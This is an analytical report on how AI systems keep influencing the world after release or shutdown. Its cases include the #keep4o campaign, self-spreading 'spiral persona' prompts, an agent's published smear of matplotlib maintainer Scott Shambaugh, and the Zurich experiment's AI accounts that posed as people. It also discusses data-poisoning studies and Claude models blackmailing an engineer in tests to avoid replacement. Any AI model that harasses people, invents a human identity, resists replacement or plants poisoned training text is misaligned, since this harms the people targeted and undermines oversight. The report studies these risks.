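*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) is the most detailed study of the first protest. It covers 1,482 English posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o, from 6 to 14 August 2025. Two researchers read every post and marked which of ten themes it contained. About 13% of posts described relying on the model for work, such as a creative business organised around the model's habits. About 27% expressed emotional attachment, and 6% expressed both. More than half fitted none of the ten themes.

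Many of the attached users regarded their companion as inseparable from the model. "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," one wrote about a character they talked to. Lai contrasts them with users of Soulmate, a companion app, some of whom tried to recreate their companions on other services after it closed. A person who believes the companion exists only in GPT-4o cannot recreate it elsewhere, so the only option left is to put pressure on OpenAI. This would explain why so few of the posts describe moving to a competitor.

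Lai also tested whether losing the choice of model turned private disappointment into public protest. A program graded each post's language about lost choice, from none to overtly coercive words such as "forced", and separately searched for language about users' rights. Rights language appeared in 27.7% of posts that mentioned lost choice and 14.9% of the others. Expressions of grief and friendship showed no clear difference between the two groups.

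The link is weaker than those percentages suggest. Posts that stated the loss of choice without coercive words used rights language no more often than the rest (14.6%). Nearly all of the strong link comes from the 31 posts with coercive words, 16 of which also mentioned rights. The corpus has only 381 accounts, so a few prolific people could have written many of those 31. People who complain of being forced are also likely to talk about rights, whatever first upset them. Lai presents the result as an association, and it fits older research in which people resist an imposed change more than an optional one. Showing that lost choice was the trigger would require comparing users who lost GPT-4o with similar users who could keep it.

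Later and larger collections of posts suggest that anger at the company became as important as affection for the model. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted roughly 57,000 posts from the movement by theme. Users' experiences with GPT-4o made up 14.9% of the posts, while OpenAI's response and trustworthiness made up about 15.3%. The attachment also extended beyond English speakers. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which compared Japanese and English reactions to the first removal, includes a Japanese user who cried all morning and asked to have the earlier model back.

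All of these studies describe people who chose to post. Users who didn't mind switching to GPT-5 and users who grieved in private left little public record.

### Spiral personas

"Rui" is a persona, a named, recognisable character that a language model plays and that users may treat as an individual. Lopez manually reviewed hundreds, possibly thousands, of accounts, mainly on Reddit, whose owners seemed to be acting on behalf of such personas. Many of the cases were very similar. Lopez called the characters "spiral personas" because their writings kept returning to spirals, recursion and the awakening of AI.

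In a typical case, around April 2025, a user reported that their ChatGPT had "awakened" as a particular character. Some users had pasted in a prompt designed to produce this, but others had not. Lopez found almost no model other than GPT-4o that produced such characters without prompting.

The user and the persona then began appearing in public as a pair, which these communities call a dyad. The user would introduce the persona on Reddit in a few lines and then post a long manifesto that the model had written. Posts about the user's older interests faded out. Many of the relationships became romantic, and the model largely wrote many of the later comments.

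Some pairs soon began spreading "seeds", short prompts that call up a similar persona in another person's chatbot. Lopez tried a few, and about half worked, even on GPT-5. Others made "spores", files that describe a specific persona in enough detail to restore it later, sometimes on a different company's model. Pairs also set up forums, campaigned for AI rights, and published manifestos, many of them meant for the training data of future models. By July, some users were posting the model's text without adding anything of their own.

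Seeds and spores don't depend on GPT-4o, because another model can play the same characters from the same instructions. Most of these characters first appeared on GPT-4o, but people still have the files after it is switched off.

Lopez found almost no cases from before January 2025 and a sharp rise at the start of April, shortly after an update to GPT-4o on 27 March. That timing is reasonable evidence that something in the model contributed. Lopez also saw activity decline in August and attributes this to GPT-4o's removal. The timing is weaker evidence for that explanation, because paying users had GPT-4o back within days and the stage at which models wrote nearly everything had already peaked in June and July. The decline would look much the same if people were simply losing interest in a fad.

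Lopez saw few of the conversations behind the posts, so it is usually unclear whether the user or the model suggested a project. Nobody has counted the users who never followed this pattern, so it is unknown how common the pattern is, or whether the risk factors Lopez lists, including heavy drug use, mental illness and an interest in mysticism, are more frequent among users who fit the pattern than among other people on Reddit. Lopez arranged the stages by month partly to make the story easier to follow, and individual cases varied in order and speed.

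A commenter objected to the essay's comparison with parasites. The commenter argued that people who believe a sentient being in distress has asked for their help would naturally post its messages, and that if they are mistaken about the being, they are misguided altruists rather than hosts of a parasite. The commenter likened the essay to an account of Christianity that describes how the Bible gets copied but never mentions that Christians believe it.

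Lopez replied that many of these users do act from altruism and curiosity, but that the personas also inflated their sense of their own importance. On this view, the relationship can be parasitic even when the user takes part willingly. The argument depends on the claim that most cases are harmful, which readers cannot check because Lopez published little about individual users' beliefs, partly to avoid exposing them to hostility.

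*Persona Parasitology*, a follow-up essay, argues that what spreads is a pattern of text, and that the persona is only a symptom of it. A persona could then be sincere and kind while the prompt that produces it spreads because it gets people to post. The essay predicts that by late 2026 the pattern should have split into distinct strains, some suited to long private relationships and others to rapid spread on forums. If the personas still all look alike, that would be evidence against strong selection, according to the essay. Testing this prediction would take a new survey like Lopez's.

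### UFAIR

At least one organisation grew out of a user's relationship with an AI persona. The businessman Michael Samadi founded the United Foundation for AI Rights (UFAIR) in December 2024 after conversations with a GPT-4o persona called Maya, according to *Debate About AI Rights and Welfare Includes Concerns About Mental Health Risks* (Crouse, 2025). This was some months before the surge in spiral personas, so a user could become an AI-rights advocate without them.

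By the following summer, UFAIR described itself as having three human and seven AI members. ITC.ua's *An AI rights advocacy group consisting of humans and AI has emerged* reported that the AI members ran on GPT-4o and that Maya had written all or part of many of the group's blog posts. In a press release that October, UFAIR (2025) named Maya as a cofounder and claimed to work in more than 15 countries.

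The group outlasted the model's retirement from ChatGPT. In September 2026, *Pazzi per l'Intelligenza artificiale* (Vinciguerra, 2026) described the group as collecting conversations as evidence in defence of AI systems and opposing the shutdown of programs that show a personality. Because the article draws on an interview in *The Guardian* and treats the foundation as new, it shows that Samadi was still speaking for the cause but gives little idea of how much the group does. It also doesn't say whether Samadi moved the Maya persona to another model, used it through the API or lost it. The foundation can continue in any of these cases because it has a human founder, a name and a website.

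### Three explanations

One explanation is that GPT-4o itself produced the loyalty that later protected it. OpenAI trained the model partly on people's ratings of its answers, which rewarded replies that made people feel understood. VentureBeat describes a resulting loop in which people who felt soothed used the model more and became readier to defend it. Roon considered the campaign a sign that the model was unsafe. The timing of the spiral personas supports this explanation, as does the similarity of what they wrote for users with very different interests.

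Another explanation is that this was an ordinary consumer protest. People complain when a company takes away a product they pay for, and OpenAI had done so overnight. The posts about broken work routines and the anger over lost choice fit this explanation well. It explains less well why people held a memorial, or why they would settle for a promise to keep a file they could not open. But fans of other discontinued things sometimes ask for an archive too, so this is only moderate evidence against it.

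The last possibility is that users mainly heard their own beliefs repeated back to them. Lopez found some personas that rejected spiral ideas, and these seemed to match their users' opinions. An interest in mysticism was common among the people involved. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) likewise interprets the wider campaign as grief at a replacement rather than a judgement that the new models were less capable. But agreement with the user can't be the full explanation if people who had never met got the same odd imagery. Some of that imagery probably came from shared training, and some from prompts copied between forums.

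The three explanations are compatible, and different people probably fit different ones. A designer who lost a reliable tool and someone who wrote a spiral manifesto may have signed the same petition for very different reasons. Their campaigning is residual influence in either case, since neither would campaign for GPT-4o if it had never talked to anyone. Better notice from the developer would help the designer, but if the training produced the attachment, the developer would have to change how it trains the next model.

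None of this evidence shows that GPT-4o planned to be kept. Training on human approval can produce loyal users without any plan. Lopez thinks the personas' spread was most likely unplanned too, but suspects that the successful campaign of August 2025 may have been more than luck. Personas' statements about their own wishes are not conclusive, because a model can produce a plea for survival simply by continuing a story the user has begun. OpenAI's conversation logs would be much better evidence, because they could show whether GPT-4o raised its retirement unprompted, whether it asked users to campaign, and whether it did so more often with people who seemed likely to agree.

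### How developers retire models

AI developers can soften a model's retirement mainly by giving notice, helping users move to a new model, and preserving the old one.

Under its API policy, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it shuts down generally available models and three months for specialised variants, but previews may get as little as two weeks. OpenAI emails affected customers and names a replacement. Some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date. In practice, the last two dated versions of GPT-4o got three months' notice, from 14 October 2026 to 14 January 2027.

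ChatGPT's users, who were more likely to be losing a companion, got much less notice. They had no real warning in August 2025 and fifteen days in 2026. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) accuses OpenAI of breaking its promises about the model's future and about notice. The complaint about notice has some merit, because VentureBeat had reported that OpenAI publicly committed to giving substantial warning before any further removal.

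To ease the move, OpenAI automatically transferred existing conversations to newer models, and it had already added controls for warmth and enthusiasm. These measures may be enough for a user who wants a friendly assistant, but they offer little to someone who believes that Rui existed only in GPT-4o.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has gone furthest on preservation. In November 2025 it promised to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. According to QbitAI, it also interviews models before retirement about their development and use, and records the answers. When it retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026, it kept the model available to paying users. The model's interview answers included a wish to keep writing, and Anthropic set up a blog for it a few weeks later. Storing the weights privately meets the GPT-4o campaigners'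 most modest demand without giving anyone else the model, but only continued access spares users the loss.

Nobody has tested whether these measures reduce the reaction. The August 2025 protest succeeded and the February 2026 protest failed, but in August OpenAI had removed a model that a large part of its audience used every day. By February only a small minority still chose it, so a weaker protest was likely with or without notice. Notice also gives opponents time to organise, and the petition passed 20,000 signatures after the January announcement. Still, notice probably helps people with mainly practical problems, because they can test a replacement while the old model still works. It at least lets grieving users say goodbye, which one user Lai quotes had wanted to do but couldn't.

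If a model is harmful, retiring it slowly prolongs the harm. Seven lawsuits filed in November 2025 allege that GPT-4o manipulated users' emotions in long conversations. The Tech Justice Law Project, a group suing OpenAI, blamed the model for harm to scores of people, including suicides, in its *TJLP Statement on OpenAI Retiring Dangerous ChatGPT 4o Model* (2026). If that is right, the six months of renewed access that the first protest won prolonged users' exposure to a dangerous model. Releasing the weights would be riskier still, since OpenAI could never withdraw them. OpenAI's notice periods allow a faster shutdown for safety reasons, but the users most at risk from a model like this may also fight hardest to keep it.

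## What happens to published content after its author is gone

GPT-4o's supporters have to keep organising to have any effect, while a published page only has to stay hosted. Other people may also copy the page, quote it or argue about it, and what they post stays online if the original is taken down.

### From posting to removal

One of the guides on Holloway's website gives the wrong washing temperature. While the agent was running, it could have corrected the page in seconds. Now only someone who can log in to the website can correct it, which is easy enough for Holloway's owner. It would be harder if the agent had opened its own account on a publishing site, because the password might exist only in the agent's files. An owner who wiped those files would have to ask the hosting company to take the page down.

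Search engines also keep a version of the text. Their crawlers, programs that visit web pages automatically, copy what they find into an index that the engine uses to produce results. After the owner corrects the guide, a search may still show the old temperature until the crawler returns. The search company can update or remove its entry, but removing the entry leaves the page online for anyone who has a link.

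Two other sites have copied the guide, including its mistake, and a web archive may have saved it too. The best-known archive, the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, stores dated copies of pages, some at visitors' request. Holloway's owner can ask each of these sites to correct its copy but can't change the copy directly. The owner has to find the copies first, which is hard if they don't link back to Holloway.

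Suppose a cycling magazine then repeats the temperature in its own words. A search for the guide's wording won't find the article, and the magazine's editor has no reason to suspect a mistake. Even if the owner corrects the original, the false figure could remain in several places, not counting any AI system that has learned from the page or reads it later.

### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

In February 2026 an AI agent published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a software developer, and within about a week the text had gone through most of these stages. Shambaugh is one of the volunteers who maintain matplotlib, a free tool for drawing charts with about 130 million downloads a month. Shambaugh (2026) explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the volunteers were struggling to review a surge of poor machine-written code, so they required every submission to have a human who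 could show that they understood it.

An agent called MJ Rathbun submitted code that ran 36% faster in the agent's own tests. It used OpenClaw, free software that lets people run agents on their own computers. Shambaugh closed the request because the volunteers had reserved the task for human contributors, as practice for beginners. Shambaugh had spent longer describing the improvement than it would have taken to make it. The maintainers later decided the speed gain was too unreliable to be worthwhile, so they would not have accepted the code from a human either.

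The agent searched through Shambaugh's past work and published a post of about 1,100 words with Shambaugh's name in the title. It blamed the refusal on prejudice and insecurity, accused Shambaugh of hypocrisy for submitting similar improvements, and stated invented details as fact. It then linked to the post from the refused request, where other developers would see it. The agent listed what it had done in a second post dated the same day, *Two Hours of War* (2026), including that it had "made it a permanent public record". A language model can pick up such phrases from online quarrels in its training data, so the wording is only weak evidence that the agent planned to make the attack last.

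Publishing on GitHub Pages helped the agent's post last. This is a free web hosting service from GitHub, a site where many programmers share their code. GitHub normally keeps earlier versions of a site's files, so an account holder who deletes a post also has to erase it from that history, and still can't delete copies that other users have made.

Shambaugh spent hours that day drafting a reply, which appeared on 12 February. About a quarter of the online comments Shambaugh saw still sided with the agent, usually where someone had linked directly to the agent's blog. That share is an impression rather than a count, and people who already disliked matplotlib's policy may have been more likely to share the agent's version. But many readers plausibly believed whichever account they saw first, since checking the agent's story meant reading a long technical discussion.

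On Friday 13 February, Edwards and Orland covered the dispute for the technology site Ars Technica in *After a routine code rejection, an AI agent published a hit piece*. The article included quotations attributed to Shambaugh's blog that an AI tool had made up. Shambaugh guessed that the tool could not open the blog, which blocks such programs, and had produced plausible sentences instead. One invented quotation was a warning that inaccurate content can become part of a lasting public record.

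According to a reader's comment on Shambaugh's blog, an Ars staff member announced that same Friday that the site had pulled the story. But TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* reports that an editor's note replaced the article two days later. The article was up for two days at most, but a web archive and at least one personal website kept copies.

Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (2026) admitted that the quotations were fabricated and called this a serious failure. But Shambaugh asked the site to restore the article's text and explain exactly what was wrong with it. Some readers had taken a vaguer statement, that the story did not meet the site's standards, as casting doubt on the whole incident. Deleting an article can therefore leave readers with a new false belief if they can't see which part was wrong.

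Reports conflict on whether anyone removed the attack. NDTV's *AI Bot Tries To Publicly Shame Developer After Its Code Gets Rejected* reported that the post later came down and that the agent admitted it had "crossed a line". The agent did apologize, but Shambaugh wrote, after the operator had come forward, that the attack had stayed up after the apology, and took this as a sign that nobody was supervising the agent. Shambaugh was following the agent's activity closely and is probably the more reliable source.

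The operator came forward anonymously after letting the agent run for another six days. The Decoder reported that the operator apologised and denied ordering the post or reading it in advance. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed it, and a 5% chance that a person had pretended to be an agent. A commenter on Schneier's *Malicious AI* (2026) objected that nobody can call the agent autonomous without seeing its instructions. Whether the agent acted on its own affects who is to blame, but the post would have stayed online in any of these cases.

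Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and it stopped. Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026) reported that the operator was deleting the virtual machine and server the agent ran on. This could not take down the blog, because GitHub hosted it. The victim and the victim's supporters, who had the best reasons to want the text gone, also helped preserve it. Shambaugh asked GitHub not to delete the agent's account, so that a public record would remain, and a comment under Shambaugh's first post had already recommended linking to archived copies in case the operator deleted the originals.

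People kept retelling the story long after the agent stopped. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, holds copies of Shambaugh's posts. Actuarial Review's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* recounted the episode for actuaries that spring. In November, nine months after the attack, Matias (2026) linked to Shambaugh's first post while asking for examples of harassment by AI agents. All three tell or link to Shambaugh's side. The agent's text is still part of the record, but readers of these sources see it as evidence of what the agent did.

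Shambaugh's reply had worked "for now", in the words of the third post, but Shambaugh was unusually well prepared, with a blog, knowledge of how such agents work and most of a day to spare. Someone without those advantages might never reply, and the attack could then be the only account a future employer finds. Such a case would also be much less likely to make the news, so Shambaugh's famous case probably makes replies look more effective than they usually are.

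### Texts that outlast a ban

A website can also cut off an agent without its operator's help by banning its account. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* describes an agent called Tom that worked on several Wikipedia articles, including two about methods for training and supervising AI. Volunteer editors banned Tom, but the ban stopped it only on Wikipedia, and it complained in several posts on its own blog that it could no longer reply to the editors.

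Banning a Wikipedia account doesn't delete its earlier edits, so volunteer editors have to decide which to keep. This is fairly easy because each article's history records who added what, and any editor can remove a bad sentence without access to the original author's account. A false statement on Wikipedia therefore lasts only until somebody notices it and bothers to fix it, whereas one on an abandoned blog may last as long as the host does. However, many sites reuse Wikipedia's text, and their copies may still contain the error after an editor corrects the article.

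Several institutions tried to undo an experiment on Reddit, but the comments it produced survived. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it, without disclosing that the accounts were AI. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) describe the experiment as halted, but their chronology shows that it had already finished when the researchers contacted the forum's moderators on 17 March.

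The moderators told users about the experiment on 26 April. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reported that the university stood by its approval of the study but had given the lead researcher a warning. Reddit banned the accounts, and the draft paper was taken offline. The university told 404 Media that the results would not be published. But Reddit let the moderators release an archive, which now contains 1,532 comments from 33 accounts.

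Jaidka and Ahmed used the archive to study how the accounts had argued. An AI model labelled the comments, and the researchers checked samples of its work. In 43% of comments the account claimed a personal identity, such as a profession or a history of trauma, and 65% appealed to personal experience that no model could have had. The archive preserves the comments but doesn't record which of several models wrote each one, so nobody can use it to compare the models.

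Someone who opens the archive today knows that a machine invented these people, but the original participants learned this only between about six weeks and five months after the conversations. Each account reportedly received between 6 and 12 "deltas", the forum's mark for a changed opinion. If those changes faded as quickly as the ones in the persuasion experiments, much of the effect had gone by the time participants learned the truth, but the disclosure came too late to affect anything they had already said or done.

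### What disappears without anyone's help

All these texts became controversial, which gave people a reason to save them. People have no such reason to save most web pages. The Pew Research Center (2024), in *When Online Content Disappears*, checked a sample of almost a million pages that a web archive had recorded between 2013 and 2023. By October 2023, 38% of the pages recorded in 2013 no longer existed at their old addresses, and 8% of those recorded in 2023 were already gone.

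If pages disappeared at a constant rate, losing 38% in ten years would mean losing just under 5% a year. Losing 8% within months is much faster, so fragile pages seem to disappear early and the rest last longer, though the two figures come from different sets of pages. Pages can disappear without anyone deciding to remove them, such as when a company closes, a subscription lapses, or a redesign changes every address. An agent's pages may be at particular risk, since an operator who stops paying for the agent may also stop paying for its website. Free hosting, like that used for the attack on Shambaugh, removes this risk.

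The survey counted addresses, so it counted a page as lost even if someone had copied it elsewhere. It also found that 54% of English Wikipedia articles had at least one reference linking to a page that no longer existed. A claim can thus keep circulating after its source is gone, when readers can't check whether the source ever corrected it.

Attention to a page usually fades long before the page disappears. *The Half-Life of a Tweet* (Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan, 2023) estimated that a post on Twitter received half its views within about 80 minutes. Many pages never attract readers at all. Ahrefs, which sells search marketing tools, estimated in 2023 that 96.55% of the pages in its index received no visitors from Google. That figure leaves out visitors from links and social media, but it fits the general pattern of a few pages getting nearly all the readers.

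An ordinary post by an agent will therefore probably have little lasting influence, even if it stays online for years. The important exceptions are pages that someone will look for later. A page about a private person might have no visitors for three years and then matter a great deal when an employer searches for that name. A guide to washing a bag stays useful because new customers need it every year. For such pages, the total number of readers is a poor measure of the harm a mistake can do.

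### Corrections and retractions

A correction usually has to reach readers separately from the original, and many people who saw the original never see it. In *Selective Exposure to Misinformation*, Guess, Nyhan and Reifler (2018) examined Americans' web browsing around the 2016 presidential election. About one person in four visited a site that published fabricated news. In their data, people who read a fabricated article almost never went on to read a fact-check of a claim in it.

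Science has a more formal system, in which a journal can retract a seriously flawed paper by marking it as unreliable while leaving it available. In *Continued use of retracted papers*, Hsiao and Schneider (2021) examined about 13,000 passages in biomedical articles that cited a paper after its retraction, and found that only 5.4% acknowledged the retraction. Some of the other passages may have cited a harmless detail rather than a false result, but the finding suggests that a retraction notice often fails to reach people who write about the paper later.

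Even when a correction reaches readers, the false claim can go on shaping their reasoning. Psychologists call this the "continued influence effect". Johnson and Seifert (1994), in *Sources of the continued influence effect*, gave participants a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a cupboard, and a later one said the cupboard had been empty. Many participants remembered the correction but still drew on the paint and gas when they answered questions about the fire, for instance to explain the thick smoke.

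One explanation is that the correction, which said the cupboard was empty, ruled out the paint and gas as the cause of the fire without supplying another. When Johnson and Seifert gave participants evidence of arson as an alternative, the participants relied on the false cause much less.

False claims usually have only a small effect after they are corrected, contrary to the popular belief that corrections don't work. Walter and Tukachinsky (2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants in *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation in the Face of Correction*. After a correction, the false claim still had an average effect equivalent to a correlation of 0.05, or roughly a tenth of a standard deviation. However, most participants read the correction because a researcher showed it to them, and the browsing records suggest that people rarely see corrections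 otherwise. Getting a correction to the right people therefore seems harder than getting them to accept it.

### Which remedies work

Acting quickly matters most while a text is still spreading. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues studied the fact-checking notes that X users can attach to misleading posts in *Community Notes Reduce Engagement with and Diffusion of False Information Online* (2025). After a note appeared, a post received an estimated 46% fewer reposts than it would have without one. Over the post's whole life the reduction was only about 12%, because most of the reposting had happened before the note. These figures are for labels, but early removal has the same limit, since it can prevent only later reading and copying.

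After a day or two, taking a page down mainly helps if people find it by searching. It also removes the obvious place to put a correction. For a false accusation against a private person, taking the page down is usually still worthwhile, unless the person wants to keep the evidence, as Shambaugh did. For a guide that is mostly right, it makes more sense to leave the page up and fix it.

Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections work better when they come from whoever spread the false claim, and worse after a delay or after people have heard the claim repeatedly. Once an agent is cut off, it can no longer correct its own claims. An operator with access to the page can correct them instead, though readers who trusted the agent may not give the operator's word the same weight. MJ Rathbun apologised while it was still running, but in a separate post, so anyone who followed a link to the attack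 could miss the apology.

The evidence for notifying people who repeated a claim is less encouraging. Avenell and colleagues (2022), in *A Randomized Trial Alerting Authors*, wrote to people whose medical reviews and guidelines had cited retracted trials. In many cases the retraction was likely to change the findings. About half replied, but few had published a correction a year later. The owner of a hobby website may well do nothing, since even doctors and medical journals seldom made corrections.

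It may work better to warn writers before they repeat the claim. By September 2023, Retraction Watch's database of 42,000 retractions supplied automatic alerts to several reference-management programs, including EndNote and Zotero, so an author could learn about a retraction while still writing (Retraction Watch, *Weekend reads*, 2023). These alerts depend on permanent identifiers for papers and retraction notices from journals, and blog posts have neither.

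Holloway's owner should therefore correct the washing temperature on the original page the same afternoon, and add a line that gives the old temperature and explains what it does to the wax. Customers who remember the old advice will know why it changed. The owner should also write to the two sites that copied the guide, perhaps with a corrected paragraph to paste in, and check a month later whether they have made the change.

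## Later AI systems that learn from or read what an agent published

An AI company may copy the page before Holloway's owner corrects the washing temperature. Published text can reach another AI system in two ways. A developer may include it in training data, the material from which a later model learns. Or an agent already in use may open the page during a task and perhaps save a note about it.

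### Training and reading

In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a model repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text, and software adjusts the model's weights slightly to improve the prediction. What the model learns from a published page is mixed into billions of weights with what it learns from other pages, so nobody can delete one sentence from the model as they could from a file.

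Reading a page doesn't change a model's weights. The page enters the model's context, the text it works from during a task, and is removed when the task ends. Many agents also have a memory, a set of notes that their software loads at the start of later tasks. A bicycle shop's agent might note down Holloway's washing temperature, and the shop might copy that note to a replacement agent years later. But the note is just text in a file, so the shop can correct or delete it once somebody notices it.

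Only training can make a text's influence outlast every AI system that existed when the text was written. Suppose operators eventually shut down every AI system that was running that Tuesday and erased its memory, and the guide disappeared from the web. No AI system would then have the guide in its notes or be able to look it up. But a developer with a saved copy of the web could still train a new model on the old page, and that model might write washing advice that the next one learns from.

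### How many documents it takes

Data poisoning means planting text in training data to change what a model does. Earlier research assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the data, which for a large model would be an impractical amount of text. Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch. Their paper, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), reports that the effect of poisoning depended on the number of planted documents rather than their percentage of the training data.

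The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters and learned from 6 to 260 billion tokens, which are pieces of words. With 250 planted documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after a particular phrase and to write normally otherwise. The attack failed with 100 documents. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

Larger models are trained on more clean text, but they also need fewer examples to learn something, and Souly and colleagues suggest that these two effects offset each other. The rarity of the phrase probably helps too, because the ordinary text has no examples of anything else following it. By contrast, a false claim planted about the capital of France would be contradicted by a huge number of accurate ones.

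An agent could write 250 documents in an afternoon, but a developer would still have to collect them and keep them in the training data. The effect was also narrow, and the largest of these models is small by current standards. When the researchers continued training on only clean text, a similar hidden behaviour slowly weakened. But they found the same pattern in fine-tuning, a shorter training stage that adapts a finished model to a task. The number of planted examples largely determined whether a fine-tuned model would comply with harmful requests when a trigger phrase was present.

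The rarity of the subject may matter most for accidental influence. Hardly anyone except Holloway's agent has written about washing Holloway's bags, so few other pages contradict the wrong temperature. Three copies of one guide are far fewer than 250 documents, and a model may need more or fewer repetitions to learn a fact than to learn a habit of writing gibberish. But any information a later model has about these bags probably comes from these pages.

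The rest of the training data can also strengthen an effect. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found this in *Homeopathic Learning* by fine-tuning small models. In one experiment, a user called Michael asked for bird names, and the 600 example answers gave names that had gone out of use since the nineteenth century. A model trained only on these examples rarely sounded old-fashioned on other subjects, even when Michael asked (8.1% of answers). When the researchers added 20,000 examples in which other users made the same request and got current names, the rate for Michael rose to 71.9%, while the rate for everyone else stayed low.

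Their explanation is that the first set of examples is ambiguous. The model could learn to use the old names in response to Michael or whenever it answers questions about birds, and in training it tends to learn the second. The added examples rule that out, so the model associates the old-fashioned manner with Michael. A similar experiment with examples of cheating on tasks raised the rate of misaligned answers (harmful or contrary to the developer's intentions) from 6.7% to 15.7% under one instruction.

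All of these examples contained a deliberate trigger, and the effect vanished in a version without the trigger. An agent's name might accidentally act as a trigger if it appears in all of the agent's posts and almost nowhere else, but the experiments didn't test that.

### Ordinary writing about AI

Most of what agents publish is not an attack, but it might still affect later models if they learn from it how AI systems are supposed to behave. Some researchers worry that stories and articles about treacherous AI could make later models treacherous, a possibility they call self-fulfilling misalignment.

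*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training four models with 6.9 billion parameters each, changing only the text about AI. One model learned from ordinary web text. For another, the researchers removed most discussion of AI, along with negative portrayals of other non-human minds. The other two learned from the ordinary text plus about 1% machine-written documents in which AI systems faced difficult choices. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. All four models then chose between an acceptable and a misaligned action in thousands of invented situations. Some questions resembled the added documents, while others came from a textbook that the researchers had not used for those documents.

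| Training text | Misaligned choices, questions like the added documents | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The difference between the first two rows is the best evidence here that ordinary writing shifts a model, but it has weaknesses. A model that guessed would make the misaligned choice half the time, so 45% and 51% are both close to guessing. Each model was also trained only once, because more runs would have cost too much. Adding documents about badly behaved AI made no difference to the textbook questions, which fits poorly with the idea that such writing causes the misalignment.

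The difference also reflects a very large amount of text, since the filter removed about 46 billion tokens from pretraining. The 1,100-word attack on Scott Shambaugh would be about one part in 30 million of that. The manifestos that some GPT-4o users published for future models to learn from would presumably be a very small share too. If single texts matter only in proportion to their length, no one agent could noticeably change how models in general behave.

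It is also unclear how much of the effect remains in a finished product. Developers follow pretraining with post-training, further stages that teach a model to be helpful and safe. After the same post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with the good examples still made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained with ordinary text (9% against 34%). But the model trained with the bad examples also ended up better than the one trained with ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target.

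A test on a more capable model was less encouraging. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported training a model the size of o4-mini, a 2025 reasoning model, on 230,000 of the same documents, from either the good set or the bad set. After reasoning training, the two versions still differed in the expected direction on the original multiple-choice questions, but by less. When the models worked as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly from each other or from those of a version trained on neither set. OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect, and notes that more documents or earlier exposure might have worked better.

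In tests with invented companies, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being replaced. Anthropic said it believed the source was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" (quoted in Euronews, 2026). *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), the research behind this statement, argues that safety training had consisted almost entirely of chat, so when the model had to act in unfamiliar situations, it fell back on what pretraining had taught it to expect of an AI.

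Two results support this. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as if safety training had improved the Claude character more than AI characters in general. Training on documents about Anthropic's principles, together with stories about admirable AI systems, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The second result shows that new stories can change a model's behaviour, but it doesn't show that old stories caused the blackmail. In October 2026, the news site Silicon Canals corrected an earlier article that had presented science fiction as the proven cause. The site also notes that later models may have encountered descriptions of the blackmail test in pretraining. If so, published text could affect how models score on a test without changing how they behave elsewhere.

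An AI system's writing can have a much larger effect if a developer trains on it. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes a version of GPT-4.1 that had become misaligned after fine-tuning on unpopular tastes in art and design. The researchers then fine-tuned the original GPT-4.1 on this version's descriptions of itself. The original became misaligned too, at a slightly higher rate than the version that wrote the text. Self-descriptions from the unaltered model had no similar effect. Earlier research found that traits can pass between copies of the same model even through text that seems unrelated to those traits, so this result may not extend to a different company's model that encounters such text on the web.

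### Propaganda in chatbots' answers

A determined publisher can produce many pages of claims about a single event. Audits reported that chatbots often repeated Russian government propaganda and linked to its sites, which led to fears that bulk publishing had tainted the models. Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet* (July 2026) later raised the same concern.

A broader, automated audit, published in *PNAS* and described in Greene and Shapiro's *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026), found that leading chatbots repeat and cite such propaganda much less than earlier work suggested. When a chatbot did give the Kremlin's view, it questioned that view more than half the time. Greene and Shapiro say the earlier audits overstated the problem mainly because they used few questions and graded answers by hand.

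The American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reached a similar result with a small test. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that chatbots mostly debunked false claims spread by China, Iran and Russia, and did better than search engines. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) says the test put 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a Kyiv monastery that Russia had in fact shelled in June.

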